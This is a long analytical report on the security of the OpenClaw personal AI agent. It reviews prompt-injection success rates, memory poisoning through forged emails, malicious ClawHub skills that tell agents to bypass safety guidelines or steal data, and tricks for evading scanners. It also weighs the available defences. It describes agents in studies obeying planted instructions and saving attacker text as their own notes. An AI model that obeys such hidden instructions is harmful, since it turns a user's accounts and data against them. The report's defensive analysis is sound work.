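The agent did so badly in group chats because of the harness. Zhao and colleagues inspected the running code and found that OpenClaw passed group members' messages to the model in the same role as the owner's requests, while tool results had their own role. The attack worked even when the sender had never paired with the agent. A better model would not have helped much, because the harness in effect presented the stranger's messages as the user's. These tests predate version 2.0, but keeping the agent out of groups that include strangers is a sensible precaution in any version.

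The email row applies to the iPad task. A forged receipt would have worked about one time in five with GPT-5.3-Codex and one time in fifty with Claude Opus 4.6. The Claude figure comes from a single success, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 10%.

Older models did much worse. *From Assistant to Double Agent* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 131 risky skills from OpenClaw's public registry, for tasks such as sending messages, moving money and exporting data. In the test, the agent uses a harmless tool whose result contains an instruction to use one of the risky skills. The attack succeeds if the agent calls that skill, which seems an easier standard to meet than the one in *LivePI*. With three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini), attacks succeeded 34.2% to 66.8% of the time. The most effective wording combined several tricks.

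The headline numbers from two other studies of OpenClaw are weaker evidence about injection than they appear. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 47 hostile scenarios, and the share blocked ranged from 17.0% for DeepSeek V3.2 to 83.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. But only one of its six categories hides instructions in material the agent reads. In the others, the attacker mostly asks the agent directly, for example to open a file outside its workspace. The paper discusses one injection scenario in detail, in which the user asks for a summary of a file that contains an instruction to send out the computer's stored settings, which may include passwords. Claude and Qwen refused, Kimi, Gemini and DeepSeek complied, and GPT's behaviour varied.

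The other is *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the source of the 57% figure for OpenClaw's robustness to prompt injection. It tested one model, MiniMax M2.1, on 34 cases in six categories. The category percentages match the overall result only if the injection category had seven cases, four of them safe, and four out of seven is compatible with a true rate from about 18% to 90%. The category also mixes injected text with jailbreaks, where the user asks for something the model ought to refuse. In the case the paper prints, the user wants a message that lies to a supplier about a late payment, and no stranger's text is involved. The 57% is therefore almost no evidence of how OpenClaw handles hostile email.

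### How far the rates have fallen

Models from the second half of 2026 resist standard attacks much better than earlier models. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) used AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated tools, to test GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi K3. When the attacker had one attempt and a fixed goal unrelated to the user's task, attacks succeeded between 0.0% and 2.2% of the time.

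The lowest figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September 2026. The security company Gray Swan tested the model with 1,804 attacks that it had picked from public competitions because they worked on several models. An attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The success rate within 15 attempts was 4.8% for Claude Opus 5, 9.2% for the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most of the rest. Most of the successes against Fable 5.1 came when the model operated a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. None of the attacks succeeded when it worked through tools, as OpenClaw's agent mostly does.

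Nobody has run all these models through the same test, so the exact drop in the success rate of attacks since 2024 is unknown. Roughly, an attacker who copies a known attack succeeded a third of the time or more in 2024, and now succeeds about 1% of the time against the best models. Newer models aren't always more resistant, though. In the *INFUSE* benchmark, GPT-5.4 followed planted instructions in 12.6% of runs, less often than GPT-5 but more often than the older, smaller GPT-5-Nano, which followed them in 8.4%.

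Success rates rise again when the attacker's goal is subtler. *On Task, Off Track* also tested "near-target" attacks, which push the agent towards a wrong version of what the user asked for. On the first attempt, these succeeded 3.4% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 16.4% against DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Within three attempts, the highest rate was 32.4%, against GPT-5.6 Sol. In the iPad task, a near-target attack would make the agent tell the brother the wrong model. This may be harder for the agent to detect than an order to empty the mailbox because it closely resembles the user's request.

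Attack success rates also rise when the attacker can revise the wording. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks. The original attacks succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of the tasks. When a program could rewrite the attack in response to the agent, with up to 64 attempts, the rates rose to 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% against GPT-5.5, and between 78.81% and 95.41% against the other five. Many of these successes only corrupted the agent's answer. When the goal was to change something in an application, the rates were 7.90% for Sonnet 5 and 28.52% for GPT-5.5, still higher than those of the original attacks.

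Anthropic's own results have the same pattern. Gray Swan trained an attacking program on 40 coding scenarios and then let it make 200 attempts at each of the same 40. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 56.87% of attempts, and at least once in 38 scenarios. Anthropic describes this as a very permissive test, since a real attacker rarely knows the exact setup and may be noticed after a few tries. However, safety classifiers had diverted about 64% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was on one of those. That is encouraging for Fable 5.1, but the classifiers chose which requests to divert, so the 2,826 it answered itself may have been easier to resist.

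An attacker may also talk to the agent. *Multimodal-SEA* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to try social engineering, meaning the persuasion and false pretexts that con artists use on people, against models acting as personal agents. These attacks succeeded 11.7% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 14.3% against Kimi K3 and 34.8% against GLM 5.3 Flash. The fixed attacks in *On Task, Off Track* succeeded only 0.7% of the time against Claude Opus 5, though the two tests are too different for a close comparison.

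### Why a low rate can still add up

A personal agent reads strangers' text every day, so its chance of obeying a single hostile message understates the risk. If that chance is p for each of n independent hostile messages, the agent resists them all with probability (1 − p)^n and obeys at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.1%, 1,000 hostile messages give the 63% chance of at least one successful attack mentioned earlier. With p = 1%, the chance is 99.996%, and the user should expect about ten successful attacks. The chance reaches 50% after roughly 690 messages with p = 0.1% and 70 with p = 1%. For someone who gets 60 emails a day, 1,000 messages is under 5% of a year's mail.

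By the same formula, p has to be about 0.001%, or one in 100,000, to keep the chance of any successful attack below 1% over 1,000 messages. Researchers would need around 300,000 attempts without a single success to be reasonably confident of a rate that low. Even a perfect score on *LivePI*'s 169 cases would be compatible with a success rate of 1.8%.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is a simplification. The true chance may be lower than it suggests, because a model that ignores a certain wording once will probably ignore the hundredth copy too, and some tasks may give attackers no opportunity at all. But attackers also learn from failures, which raises the chance. Several of the tests report rates for both one attempt and many, so the formula can be compared with actual results. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are Anthropic's, as reported by VentureBeat, for a version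 of the agent that operates a graphical interface without extra safeguards.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, fixed attacks | 0.1% | 15 | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, fixed attacks | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, *BrowseSafe++* | 2.05% | 64 | 73% | 30.7% |
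| GPT-5.5, *BrowseSafe++* | 0.49% | 64 | 27% | 65.2% |

The formula is quite accurate for a few attempts with fixed attacks but poor for the longer campaigns. In the last two rows, GPT-5.5 looked about four times as safe as Sonnet 5 on a single attempt, but it was twice as vulnerable to an attacker who kept adapting. Someone choosing a model by its single-attempt rate could easily pick the wrong one.

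An attacker who has rehearsed on a copy of an agent has less need for feedback from the real target. The adaptive figures may therefore be less pessimistic for home users than they seem, even though an attacker who emails a stranger's agent usually gets no feedback. In *BrowseSafe++*, attacks succeeded against all seven agents on 284 of the 1,024 tasks, though the program had to optimise the attack for each agent separately. So rehearsing doesn't depend on finding one unusually weak model.

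### Memory poisoning

The formula treats each message as a separate risk that ends once the agent has resisted or obeyed it. But with persistent memory, one successful attack can affect the agent for months. In memory poisoning, the attacker gets the agent to save hostile text, which the harness later puts back into the prompt as the agent's own notes.

A forged receipt might claim that the user wants copies of all future receipts sent to a certain address for bookkeeping. The agent answers the question about the iPad and saves what looks like an ordinary preference to MEMORY.md. Weeks later the user asks about another purchase, the harness loads MEMORY.md at the start of the session, and the agent follows the note. By then, neither the email nor the label that marked it as untrusted is in the conversation.

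*AutoRedClaw* (2026) measured how often an attacker could plant such text in OpenClaw's files, with 30 cases for each file and four models.

| File | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMORY.md (lasting facts) | 70.0% | 63.3% | 53.3% | 73.3% |
| USER.md (preferences) | 66.7% | 73.3% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| AGENTS.md (standing instructions) | 70.0% | 70.0% | 56.7% | 86.7% |

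These rates are much higher than those for harmful actions in *LivePI*. One likely reason is that agents routinely save notes, and the note may look harmless on its own. The agent also completed the user's real task in 87% to 90% of the MEMORY.md cases, so the user would usually have had no reason to check. The higher rates only cover planting the text, which the agent still has to act on later, and sometimes it won't.

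The harness greatly affects how often these attacks succeed. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, attackers planted text in OpenClaw's AGENTS.md in 70.0% of cases and in the equivalent file of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in 43.3%. With another harness in the test, the rate for AGENTS.md was 20.0% with Sonnet 4.5 and zero with GPT-5.4.

Wang and colleagues report similar rates for changing a long-term memory, 60.4% to 71.5% without defences. In their test, though, the attacker instructs the agent directly, as if they were the user, so the result is more relevant to a shared agent, or a group chat like those in *LivePI*, than to a hostile email.

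One defence is to stop the agent from changing its own files. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) tested this on a live OpenClaw installation, with 12 attack scenarios and four models. File protection blocked 97% of the malicious changes, but it also blocked legitimate ones. An agent that can't record that its user has moved house or stopped eating meat loses much of what makes it personal. As a compromise, the agent could propose changes for the user to approve in a batch, perhaps once a week. Plain-text notes make this fairly easy, but the user has to read carefully enough to notice an unfamiliar address.

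### What each defence costs

#### Training the model

Developers can train a model to ignore planted instructions, and users benefit without having to do anything. Such training probably accounts for much of the improvement since 2024, but it works best against attacks that resemble the ones in training. In *On Task, Off Track*, 1.6% of the fixed attacks succeeded against Meta-SecAlign, an open model that Meta built specifically to resist injection. Near-target attacks succeeded in 9.6% of cases on the first attempt and 21.5% within three attempts. Against these attacks, Meta-SecAlign did no better than several models that weren't built to resist injection.

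A model can also resist an attack and still fail at its task. In *INFUSE*, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed planted instructions in only 8.4% of runs, but it completed just 52.6% of its tasks when the material contained an attack, down from 75.0% without one.

#### Labelling and filtering the text

Labels are the defense that adds the least overhead. Wang and colleagues tested special markers around inputs and a "sandwich" that places protective text on both sides. Against the most effective attack on Llama 3.1 70B, the markers cut the success rate from 66.8% to 33.5%, and the sandwich cut it to 22.0%. Each method adds a few tokens and hardly affected how often the agent used its tools. OpenClaw already labels external content, so its users have some of this protection, but attacks still succeed too often for users to rely on it.

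A filter examines the text before the model acts on it. Anthropic's filters, which it calls probes, reduced the success rate of Gray Swan's stronger attacker from 56.87% to 12.80% against Fable 5.1 and from 90.93% to 18.21% against Opus 5. Against Sonnet 5 without extended reasoning, the rate fell only from 40.30% to 37.51%. Anthropic describes the probes as a feature of many of its own products, so they might not be included when someone connects OpenClaw to a Claude model.

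Filters sometimes hold back genuine text. A shop's automated email full of instructions about returns, for example, might well look suspicious. Filters can also miss an attack with no single suspicious part. *Conartist* (2026), which tests attacks on OpenClaw with 30 different goals, describes a method that breaks the attacker's aim into steps that each look harmless, which leaves little to detect for a filter that reads one message at a time.

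#### Checking the action

The harness can also check the actions the model requests instead of changing the text it reads. Zhao and colleagues combined a simple filter with rules that allow each tool request, block it or send it to a person. With GPT-5.3-Codex, this reduced the attack success rate in *LivePI* from 27.2% to zero. On a separate set of 123 harmless tasks, the rules sent 8 of 899 tool requests for review and blocked one. At that rate, an agent that makes 200 requests a day would interrupt its user about twice a day.

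Zhao and colleagues caution against overinterpreting this result. They wrote seven of the rules specifically for resources in their own test, such as the wallet, and tried the defence with only one model. They also count requests sent for review as stopped, which assumes the reviewer rejects them. A user with more accounts to protect would need more rules and be interrupted more often.

The results of Shan and colleagues suggest that general rules are much weaker than tailored ones. Their approval layer, which looks for patterns that often indicate an attack, stopped eight more of the 47 scenarios for GPT-5.3-Codex and four more for Claude Opus 4.6, but only one or two more for each of the other models. In the scenario with the planted file, Kimi, Gemini and DeepSeek carried out the instruction even with the layer on.

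Anthropic has had better results with a general check, at least for browsing. Its "auto mode" combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Without the probes or the classifier, 2.64% of attack attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. With auto mode, none succeeded in 110 scenarios with ten attempts each. But the test reused attacks that had worked on an older Claude model, and nobody had adapted them to get past the classifier.

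#### Separating the plan from the data

Training, filters and checks all leave one model to read hostile text and decide what to do next. CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, divides the work so that no model does both:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program, such as "search the mail for iPad, find the name of the product, send it to my brother".
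2. A second model reads the emails. It has no tools, and can only fill in the values that the program asks for.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from. Before each action, it checks a policy, for example that text from the mailbox may go only to people the user has named.

A hostile email can't add a step, because the program already exists when the second model reads the email. This holds however the email is worded, so the repeated-attempts calculation no longer applies to attempts to add a step. It still applies to attempts to corrupt the values the second model extracts. That model may extract a false name from a fake receipt, and the program will then pass the name along.

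A system of this type completes fewer tasks than an unprotected agent, needs more model calls, and depends on somebody writing sensible policies. It has most trouble when the right plan depends on something the agent hasn't read yet, as in the iPad task. The question was in the brother's message, which is untrusted text, so the planning model had no access to it and could not plan a search of the mailbox. The user would have to write "my brother wants to know which iPad I got for Dad". That is a small burden in this case, but a much larger one when the agent is supposed to go through the inbox overnight and deal with whatever it finds.

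### The forged receipt again

Suppose an agent searches the user's mailbox for "iPad", and the mailbox contains a stranger's forged receipt with an instruction to forward the user's mail to an outside address. Each defence could stop the attack at a different point.

A filter first checks the search results from gog before they reach the model. If it misses the instruction, the model's training may still stop the attack, as it would have 80% to 98% of the time in the email cases in *LivePI*. If the model obeys and tries to send an email through the harness, a rule that permits messages only to people the user has mentioned blocks the request. If the model instead uses the shell to upload the mail, it may get past that rule, and then only network limits can stop it. A design like CaMeL stops the attack before any of these steps, because the program contains a search and a text to the brother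 but no step that forwards mail.

The result differs if the stranger has a less dramatic goal. The table gives a rough judgement for three possible goals, based on the tests above.

| What the forged receipt tries to do | Model training | Input filter | Rules on actions | Plan fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward the mailbox to a stranger | Usually stops it | Often stops it | Stop it, if they cover every way of sending | Stops it |
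| Save a false note for later | Much less reliable | May miss a harmless-looking note | Stop it only if they cover changes to memory | Stops it, unless the plan includes saving notes |
| Make the agent name the wrong iPad | Least reliable with a well-made fake | Has little to detect | Don't stop it | Doesn't stop it |

The user asked for a text to the brother, so the harness has no basis for refusing to send one with the wrong product name. The user might not even call this an attack, since a person could be fooled in the same way. Naming the wrong iPad does little harm, but if the user had asked the agent to find an invoice and pay it, the false value could be a bank account number, and the user would have to check it against a source other than the email.

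## Can an open market in skills be made safe?

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in email, but users install a skill so that the model will follow it. The labels, filters and training that help against hostile email therefore do little against a hostile skill, and safety depends much more on who checked the skill beforehand. ClawHub lets almost anyone publish skills. That openness is a large part of the argument for extensibility, so a remedy that ended it would also remove much of what users came for.

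### Why a skill is riskier than an app

An attacker can use any part of a skill. A script can contain ordinary malware, and plain-English instructions can get the model to do the same damage. Even the description is enough for some attacks. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a manipulated description and priority setting sent weather questions to an attacker's code.

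A browser extension that fetches a weather forecast every morning has to declare which sites it needs to access, and the browser restricts it to those sites. An OpenClaw skill for the same job can normally access everything the agent can, including the mailbox and the shell. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, points out that nothing separates a skill's logic from the agent's authority, so a malicious skill can act through accounts where the agent is already logged in.

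The big browser stores also review extensions before listing them. Package registries, where programmers share code, are a closer comparison. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript, anyone can publish without prior review, and a package usually runs with the user's full permissions. But programmers have had years to build tools for checking packages, and they can lock their projects to an exact version. Instructions in prose are harder to check because their effect depends on how a model reads them.

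### O'Reilly's demonstration and Cisco's test

In January 2026 Jamieson O'Reilly, a penetration tester, published a skill called "What Would Elon Do?" that promised to help people make decisions like Elon Musk. When someone used it, it displayed a harmless message saying that they had been hacked, according to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*.

The site ranked skills by downloads and did not check whether the same person was downloading repeatedly. O'Reilly told The Stack that he requested the file in a loop until the counter passed 4,000. Developers in seven countries then downloaded the skill before he ended the experiment. According to a case study on Prompt Risk DB, the hostile instruction was in a secondary file, and the website didn't show all of a skill's files. A user who read everything on the page could therefore have missed it.

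The Cisco test mentioned earlier used the same skill. Chang and colleagues ran their scanner on it and got nine findings, two of them critical. The skill silently sent data to a server its author controlled, and it instructed the assistant to bypass its safety guidelines. They called it "functionally malware". The test is good evidence that OpenClaw would carry out such instructions. But it covers a single skill, written by a researcher to prove a point, so it isn't a second incident and doesn't show how common malicious skills are.

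### How many skills are malicious, and how many are careless

The figure of 341 malicious skills comes from Koi (2026), a security company that audited every skill then on ClawHub. An OpenClaw agent helped with the audit, and the researcher Oren Yomtov validated every finding. A few days later Snyk (2026), which sells security tools to developers, scanned ClawHub and another registry, skills.sh, for all kinds of flaws. Snyk's *280+ Leaky Skills* (2026) covers only how skills handle passwords, keys and card numbers.

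| Count | Sample | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, start of February | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub | Malicious skills | 341 (11.9%) |
| Koi, February 16 | Over 10,700 skills on ClawHub | Malicious skills | 824 (about 7.7%) |
| Snyk, February 5 | 3,984 skills | Any critical issue, malicious or careless | 534 (13.4%) |
| Snyk, February 5 | 3,984 skills | Any security flaw | 1,467 (36.8%) |
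| Snyk on leaks | 3,984 skills | Skills that expose credentials | 283 (7.1%) |
| Research cited by Cisco | About 31,000 skills | At least one vulnerability | 26% |

According to Wang and colleagues, Snyk found 76 malicious payloads. If each was in a different skill, 1.9% of the skills in Snyk's sample were malicious, about a sixth of the rate Koi first reported. The two samples differ, and some malicious skills may have been removed before Snyk's scan.

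Koi's rate also depends heavily on what appears to be a single campaign. Koi named it ClawHavoc and attributes 335 of the 341 skills to it. Without those skills, the rate would have been 6 in 2,522, or 0.24%. The campaign's skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube tools and updaters, and told users to install a "prerequisite" that was really a program for stealing passwords. VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* gives a higher total for the campaign, traced to 12 accounts, one of which had published 677. At the time, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish skills.

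The 26% figure has been given more weight than it deserves. Wang and colleagues attribute it to Cisco, but Cisco was quoting other researchers. It is the share of skills with at least one vulnerability, which may be an honest mistake by the skill's author, so it doesn't measure how many skills are malicious.

Most of the leaky skills Snyk found are carelessly designed rather than malicious. One called buy-anything has the agent ask for the user's card number and security code, put them into a command, and offer to save the full details in memory for next time. The card number therefore goes to the model's provider and may stay in a plain text file. Snyk says such skills "are not active malware", but the same post tells readers to uninstall "these malicious agent skills". The distinction affects the remedy, because banning the publisher of buy-anything would be harsh when a better design would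 fix it. Its users could still lose money, though, because a malicious skill can read a card number saved in plain text.

All of these figures are shares of listings, not installations. Slides from KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, report that ClawHub had more than 58,800 skills and 1.2 million downloads later in 2026, or about 20 downloads per skill. Most listings have hardly any users, so 12% of listings could account for far more or far less than 12% of installations. Download counts aren't a reliable measure of installations either, since O'Reilly easily faked 4,000 downloads. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported 1.7 million downloads for one family of cloned skills. That is more than the KTH total for all of ClawHub, so the figure probably includes other marketplaces, automated downloads or both.

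### The Cline case

A user who avoids ClawHub can still get unwanted software from a publisher they trust. In the attack on Cline, the AI coding assistant, the people affected had only installed its official command-line package.

The way in was the Claude agent that Cline had set up on December 21, 2025, to sort its problem reports. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains how an attacker could get from that agent to an official release. The agent could run shell commands. It had few permissions on GitHub, but it shared temporary storage with the system that built Cline's nightly releases, and that system held the keys for publishing them.

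The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on January 1. Cline did not act until he disclosed it publicly on February 9, then removed the agent within 30 minutes. It then replaced its publishing credentials but deleted the wrong npm token, leaving the exposed one active. On February 17 somebody used that token to publish a new version of Cline. The only change, apart from the version number, was an instruction to install OpenClaw too. Cline replaced the version about eight hours later.

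Krebs on Security wrote that thousands of systems were affected. The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*, while Microsoft saw only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations. "Thousands" is plausible, but 4,000 is better treated as an upper limit on the number of affected systems, because automated build systems often download the same package repeatedly.

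Cline says that OpenClaw "does not pose a security risk" because it is a legitimate program. That understates the risk of an agent with shell access that the owner never chose to install, though a fresh copy with no model or accounts connected can't do much. The greater worry is what else the attacker could have published. Khan argues in *Clinejection* that the flaw also exposed Cline's releases for code editors, which reach millions of developers. Cline checked every editor release from that period and found nothing unauthorized.

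### Scanning

OpenClaw's first large remedy, announced in February 2026, was a partnership with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) describes how it worked. ClawHub looked up each skill in VirusTotal's records and, if it found no match, uploaded the skill for analysis by a language model. ClawHub approved skills judged benign, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It also rescanned every active skill daily.

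This catches known malware and copies of it, which would cover much of a campaign like ClawHavoc. It should have caught two skills that Unit 42 found in May. They posed as assistants for the TradingView charting service and had the same kind of fake prerequisite as more than 300 of the skills in Koi's report. But one had a verdict of "Pass" and the other had none.

Three of Unit 42's other finds suggest why scanning misses things:

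- **omnicogg** had its malicious command at the start of a file, followed by 22 MB of filler. Many scanners skip very large files, and VirusTotal returned a clean verdict.
- **money-radar** gave financial advice but fetched its list of products from the publisher's server and told the agent always to use links that earned the publisher a commission. It contained no conventional malware.
- **letssendit** had agents pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet, so that the operator could buy a new token cheaply before anyone else.

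Unit 42 found five malicious skills that had not been blocked, and OpenClaw deleted them after learning of them. Five is small for a registry of that size, but Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so the share that were malicious can't be calculated. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells Koi's product for checking such add-ons.

The instructions a skill gives the agent can also change after a scanner has checked it. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes a June demonstration in which a security firm published a harmless-looking skill that sent the agent to a web page for further instructions. The skill passed every check, and then the firm changed the page. Daily scans of the skill wouldn't help, because the skill itself stays the same. A registry could ban skills that load instructions from elsewhere, but non-malicious skills do this too. The leaky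 skill moltyverse-email, for example, sends new users to a setup guide on its own website.

Scanning restricts an open market very little as long as it flags few honest publishers. Suppose 1% of 58,800 skills are malicious, and a scanner catches 95% of those but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. It would catch 559 malicious skills, miss 29 and flag 1,164 harmless ones, so two-thirds of the flagged skills would be harmless. These rates are invented, but any scanner has this difficulty when most skills are harmless. ClawHub at least lets publishers contest false alarms, according to its *Security + Moderation*.

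### Signing and provenance

A digital signature shows that a file came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has changed it since. Provenance links a published file to the source code and the build that produced it, but neither a signature nor provenance shows that the publisher is honest.

Signatures would help with impersonation. In June 2026, Manifold Security examined 1,508 listings on ClawHub and found 23 whose names began with "@OpenClaw/" or "@ClawHub/" although outsiders had published them. It found no malicious code in them. DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*, a machine-written news brief, reports that ClawHub restricted the names on June 17 and had removed the listings by June 19. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) treats the same problem as a supply-chain risk. Checking that publishers own the names they use would have prevented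 it and left the market almost as open.

Signatures can also mislead. In November, researchers at AIR Security described fake "improved" versions of popular skills for coding agents. The fakes included a genuine, validly signed updater from the text editor Notepad++, which loaded the attacker's file from the same folder and installed a password stealer. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that 487 public code repositories still carried the malicious files on November 26, 413 of them copies of other repositories. One of the fake skills was still on skills.sh, with a "PASS" from three audits.

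Provenance would have made the rogue Cline release easier to spot, because the attacker published it with a stolen token rather than through Cline's build system. Cline has since adopted provenance and got rid of long-lived npm tokens. But an attacker who gets inside the build system, as Khan's attack made possible, can produce a malicious file with genuine provenance. In September attackers compromised a legitimate OpenClaw memory plugin from MemTensor, reportedly by taking publishing tokens from its release system, according to ClawBeat's *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026), an AI-generated summary. The malware started whenever the gateway did. Choosing the plugin for its known publisher gave users no protection.

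How much an identity check restricts openness depends on what a publisher has to prove. Requiring a key would exclude hardly anyone, since its owner can be anonymous. Requiring a passport or a registered company would shut out many hobbyists, and criminals can use stolen identities. Publishing limits for new accounts seem better. If each new account could publish only ten skills, the attackers behind those 1,184 skills would have needed 119 accounts instead of 12. Few honest newcomers have more than ten skills to publish in their first week.

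### Permissions for each skill

With enforced permissions, the weather skill could contact only a weather service. It could still give a wrong forecast, but it couldn't read the mailbox, no matter what its instructions were or how they later changed. Enforcing permissions is the only remedy discussed here that would limit the damage from a skill that every reviewer had approved.

ClawHub has part of this, since its skills already list the programs and keys they need, but the list doesn't restrict what a skill can access.

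Enforcing limits is harder for skills than for browser extensions. An extension is a separate program, so the browser can identify which extension made a request. A skill is mostly text in the model's prompt, next to the user's message and perhaps several other skills. When the model issues a command, the harness can't identify which of these led to it. To enforce limits on each skill, the harness would have to run it in its own session, with only the tools and credentials the skill declared, and pass back a limited result.

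That would break up some useful combinations. The agent needs to search the mail and send a text message to answer the question about the father's iPad. If separate skills handle the two jobs, something has to carry the product's name from one to the other, and a hostile skill could try to send more than the name. Publishers are also tempted to request broad permissions, and users can easily grant them. O'Reilly thinks people stop reading permission requests by about the tenth one. Money-radar would have stayed within its permissions, since a skill that compares financial products has a good reason to fetch a list of them.

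Even so, permissions would leave the market almost as open to publishers. Anyone could still publish anything, and the user would decide what each skill can access. Most of the burden would fall on OpenClaw's developers, who would have to build the separation, and on users who like the agent to improvise.

### Human review

A person who reads a skill can notice things that a malware scanner doesn't look for. For example, money-radar's instruction to always use the commission links was written in ordinary Chinese prose. O'Reilly is more pessimistic and says "You can't audit runtime behaviour by reading static files", because what matters is how the model interprets them. This is true of subtle cases and of skills that load their instructions from elsewhere, but his own skill was not subtle, and a reviewer who had all of its files could have found the hostile instruction.

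The main obstacle is the number of skills to review. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's developers acknowledged early on that they couldn't review everything people submitted. ClawHub grew by more than 7,800 skills in the first half of February, or about 520 a day. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take 130 hours a day, the work of about 16 full-time reviewers, not counting updates. Quick reviews would also miss some attacks. In two of the malicious skills that Koi found, the attacker had hidden a backdoor around line 180 of a working program, where it ran during ordinary searches.

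Compulsory review would reduce openness more than any other measure here, because publishers would have to wait and someone would have to decide which skills deserve a place. A small reviewed collection alongside the open registry would be more realistic. It would suit newcomers, who mostly want the same few skills, and people with unusual needs could still use the registry. Reviewers would also have to check each update, because the cloned skills in TechRadar's report got their malicious code only after publication.

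### Skills that the agent writes for itself

Agents that extend themselves, which Steinberger is enthusiastic about, might let users avoid the market. If the agent can write a skill in two minutes, as it did for the MacStories reviewer, the user may not need a stranger's. An attacker then has no publisher to impersonate and no popularity to fake, and the skill can be short enough to read. This approach doesn't make the system any less open, though each user has to repeat work that someone else has already done.

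But the agent has to learn the task from somewhere. The reviewer gave it a link to an article, and malicious instructions in that article could have ended up in the skill. SiliconANGLE notes that such agents also keep refining their skills without being asked, so a skill that was fine when the user read it may be different a month later. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes skills that already use this kind of persistence to change what the agent will do the next time it runs. An agent can also copy insecure practices, such as saving a key in plain text, and no registry will scan the skills it writes.

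For a simple job, a skill the agent writes itself is probably still safer than an unknown one from ClawHub, if the user reads it and the agent can't change it afterwards without approval.

### ClawHub in late 2026

ClawHub is much better protected than it was in January. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported in March that it had no rigorous static auditing or signature checks before release, but the claim about auditing was already becoming out of date. ClawHub now uses NVIDIA's SkillSpector and Tencent's A.I.G to look for dangerous patterns, and its own system, ClawScan, weighs their findings. VirusTotal's results have become one more input, and OpenClaw says they don't replace its own analysis.

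According to OpenClaw, the main test is coherence, meaning whether a skill's name, description and requested authority fit its contents. This is a sensible test because a mail skill needs to read mail but a weather skill doesn't. It might also catch careless skills that a malware scanner would pass. However, a language model does at least part of the judging, and hostile text in a skill can fool the model that reads it. In April, ClawHub (2026) listed GPT-5-mini as the model behind a "benign" verdict. ClawScan is also available as a free tool, according to its page on pkg.go.dev. Honest publishers can use it to fix problems before they upload a skill, but attackers can also use it to check whether a malicious skill would pass.

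Removal remains slow and incomplete. In February ClawHub took down a fake version of its own command-line tool, but Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reported that a near-copy named clawdhub1 already had almost 100 installations. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub also refers people who find a flaw in someone else's skill to the skill's publisher. That is reasonable for an open registry, but it leaves a carelessly written skill unfixed if its author has lost interest.

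OpenClaw's *Security Audits* calls audit results "strong safety signals" but not a guarantee. With tens of thousands of skills, even a very good audit will miss some bad ones, and a single bad skill can use everything the agent has access to. ClawHub can stay open and become fairly safe for people who install a handful of established skills and limit what the agent can reach, but it can't yet be safe for someone who installs whatever looks useful on a computer with the default settings. More scanning would help that person somewhat. Enforced permissions would help much more, while still letting ClawHub accept skills from anyone.

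## Does the surrounding software hold its boundaries?

A flaw in the harness, the software that enforces the agent's permissions, may give an attacker everything the agent can reach, even if the model never obeys a hostile email. OpenClaw's maintainers have disclosed hundreds of such flaws. The evidence suggests that the software was more secure by the fall of 2026 than in January. But the default settings still don't include a sandbox, and the new features for sharing an agent are designed for users who all trust each other.

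### Gateways left open to the internet

The gateway normally accepts only local connections. Some owners open it to outside connections so they can reach the browser app from elsewhere, or because they run OpenClaw on a rented server. If they set up authentication badly, anyone who finds the address has the same control as the owner.

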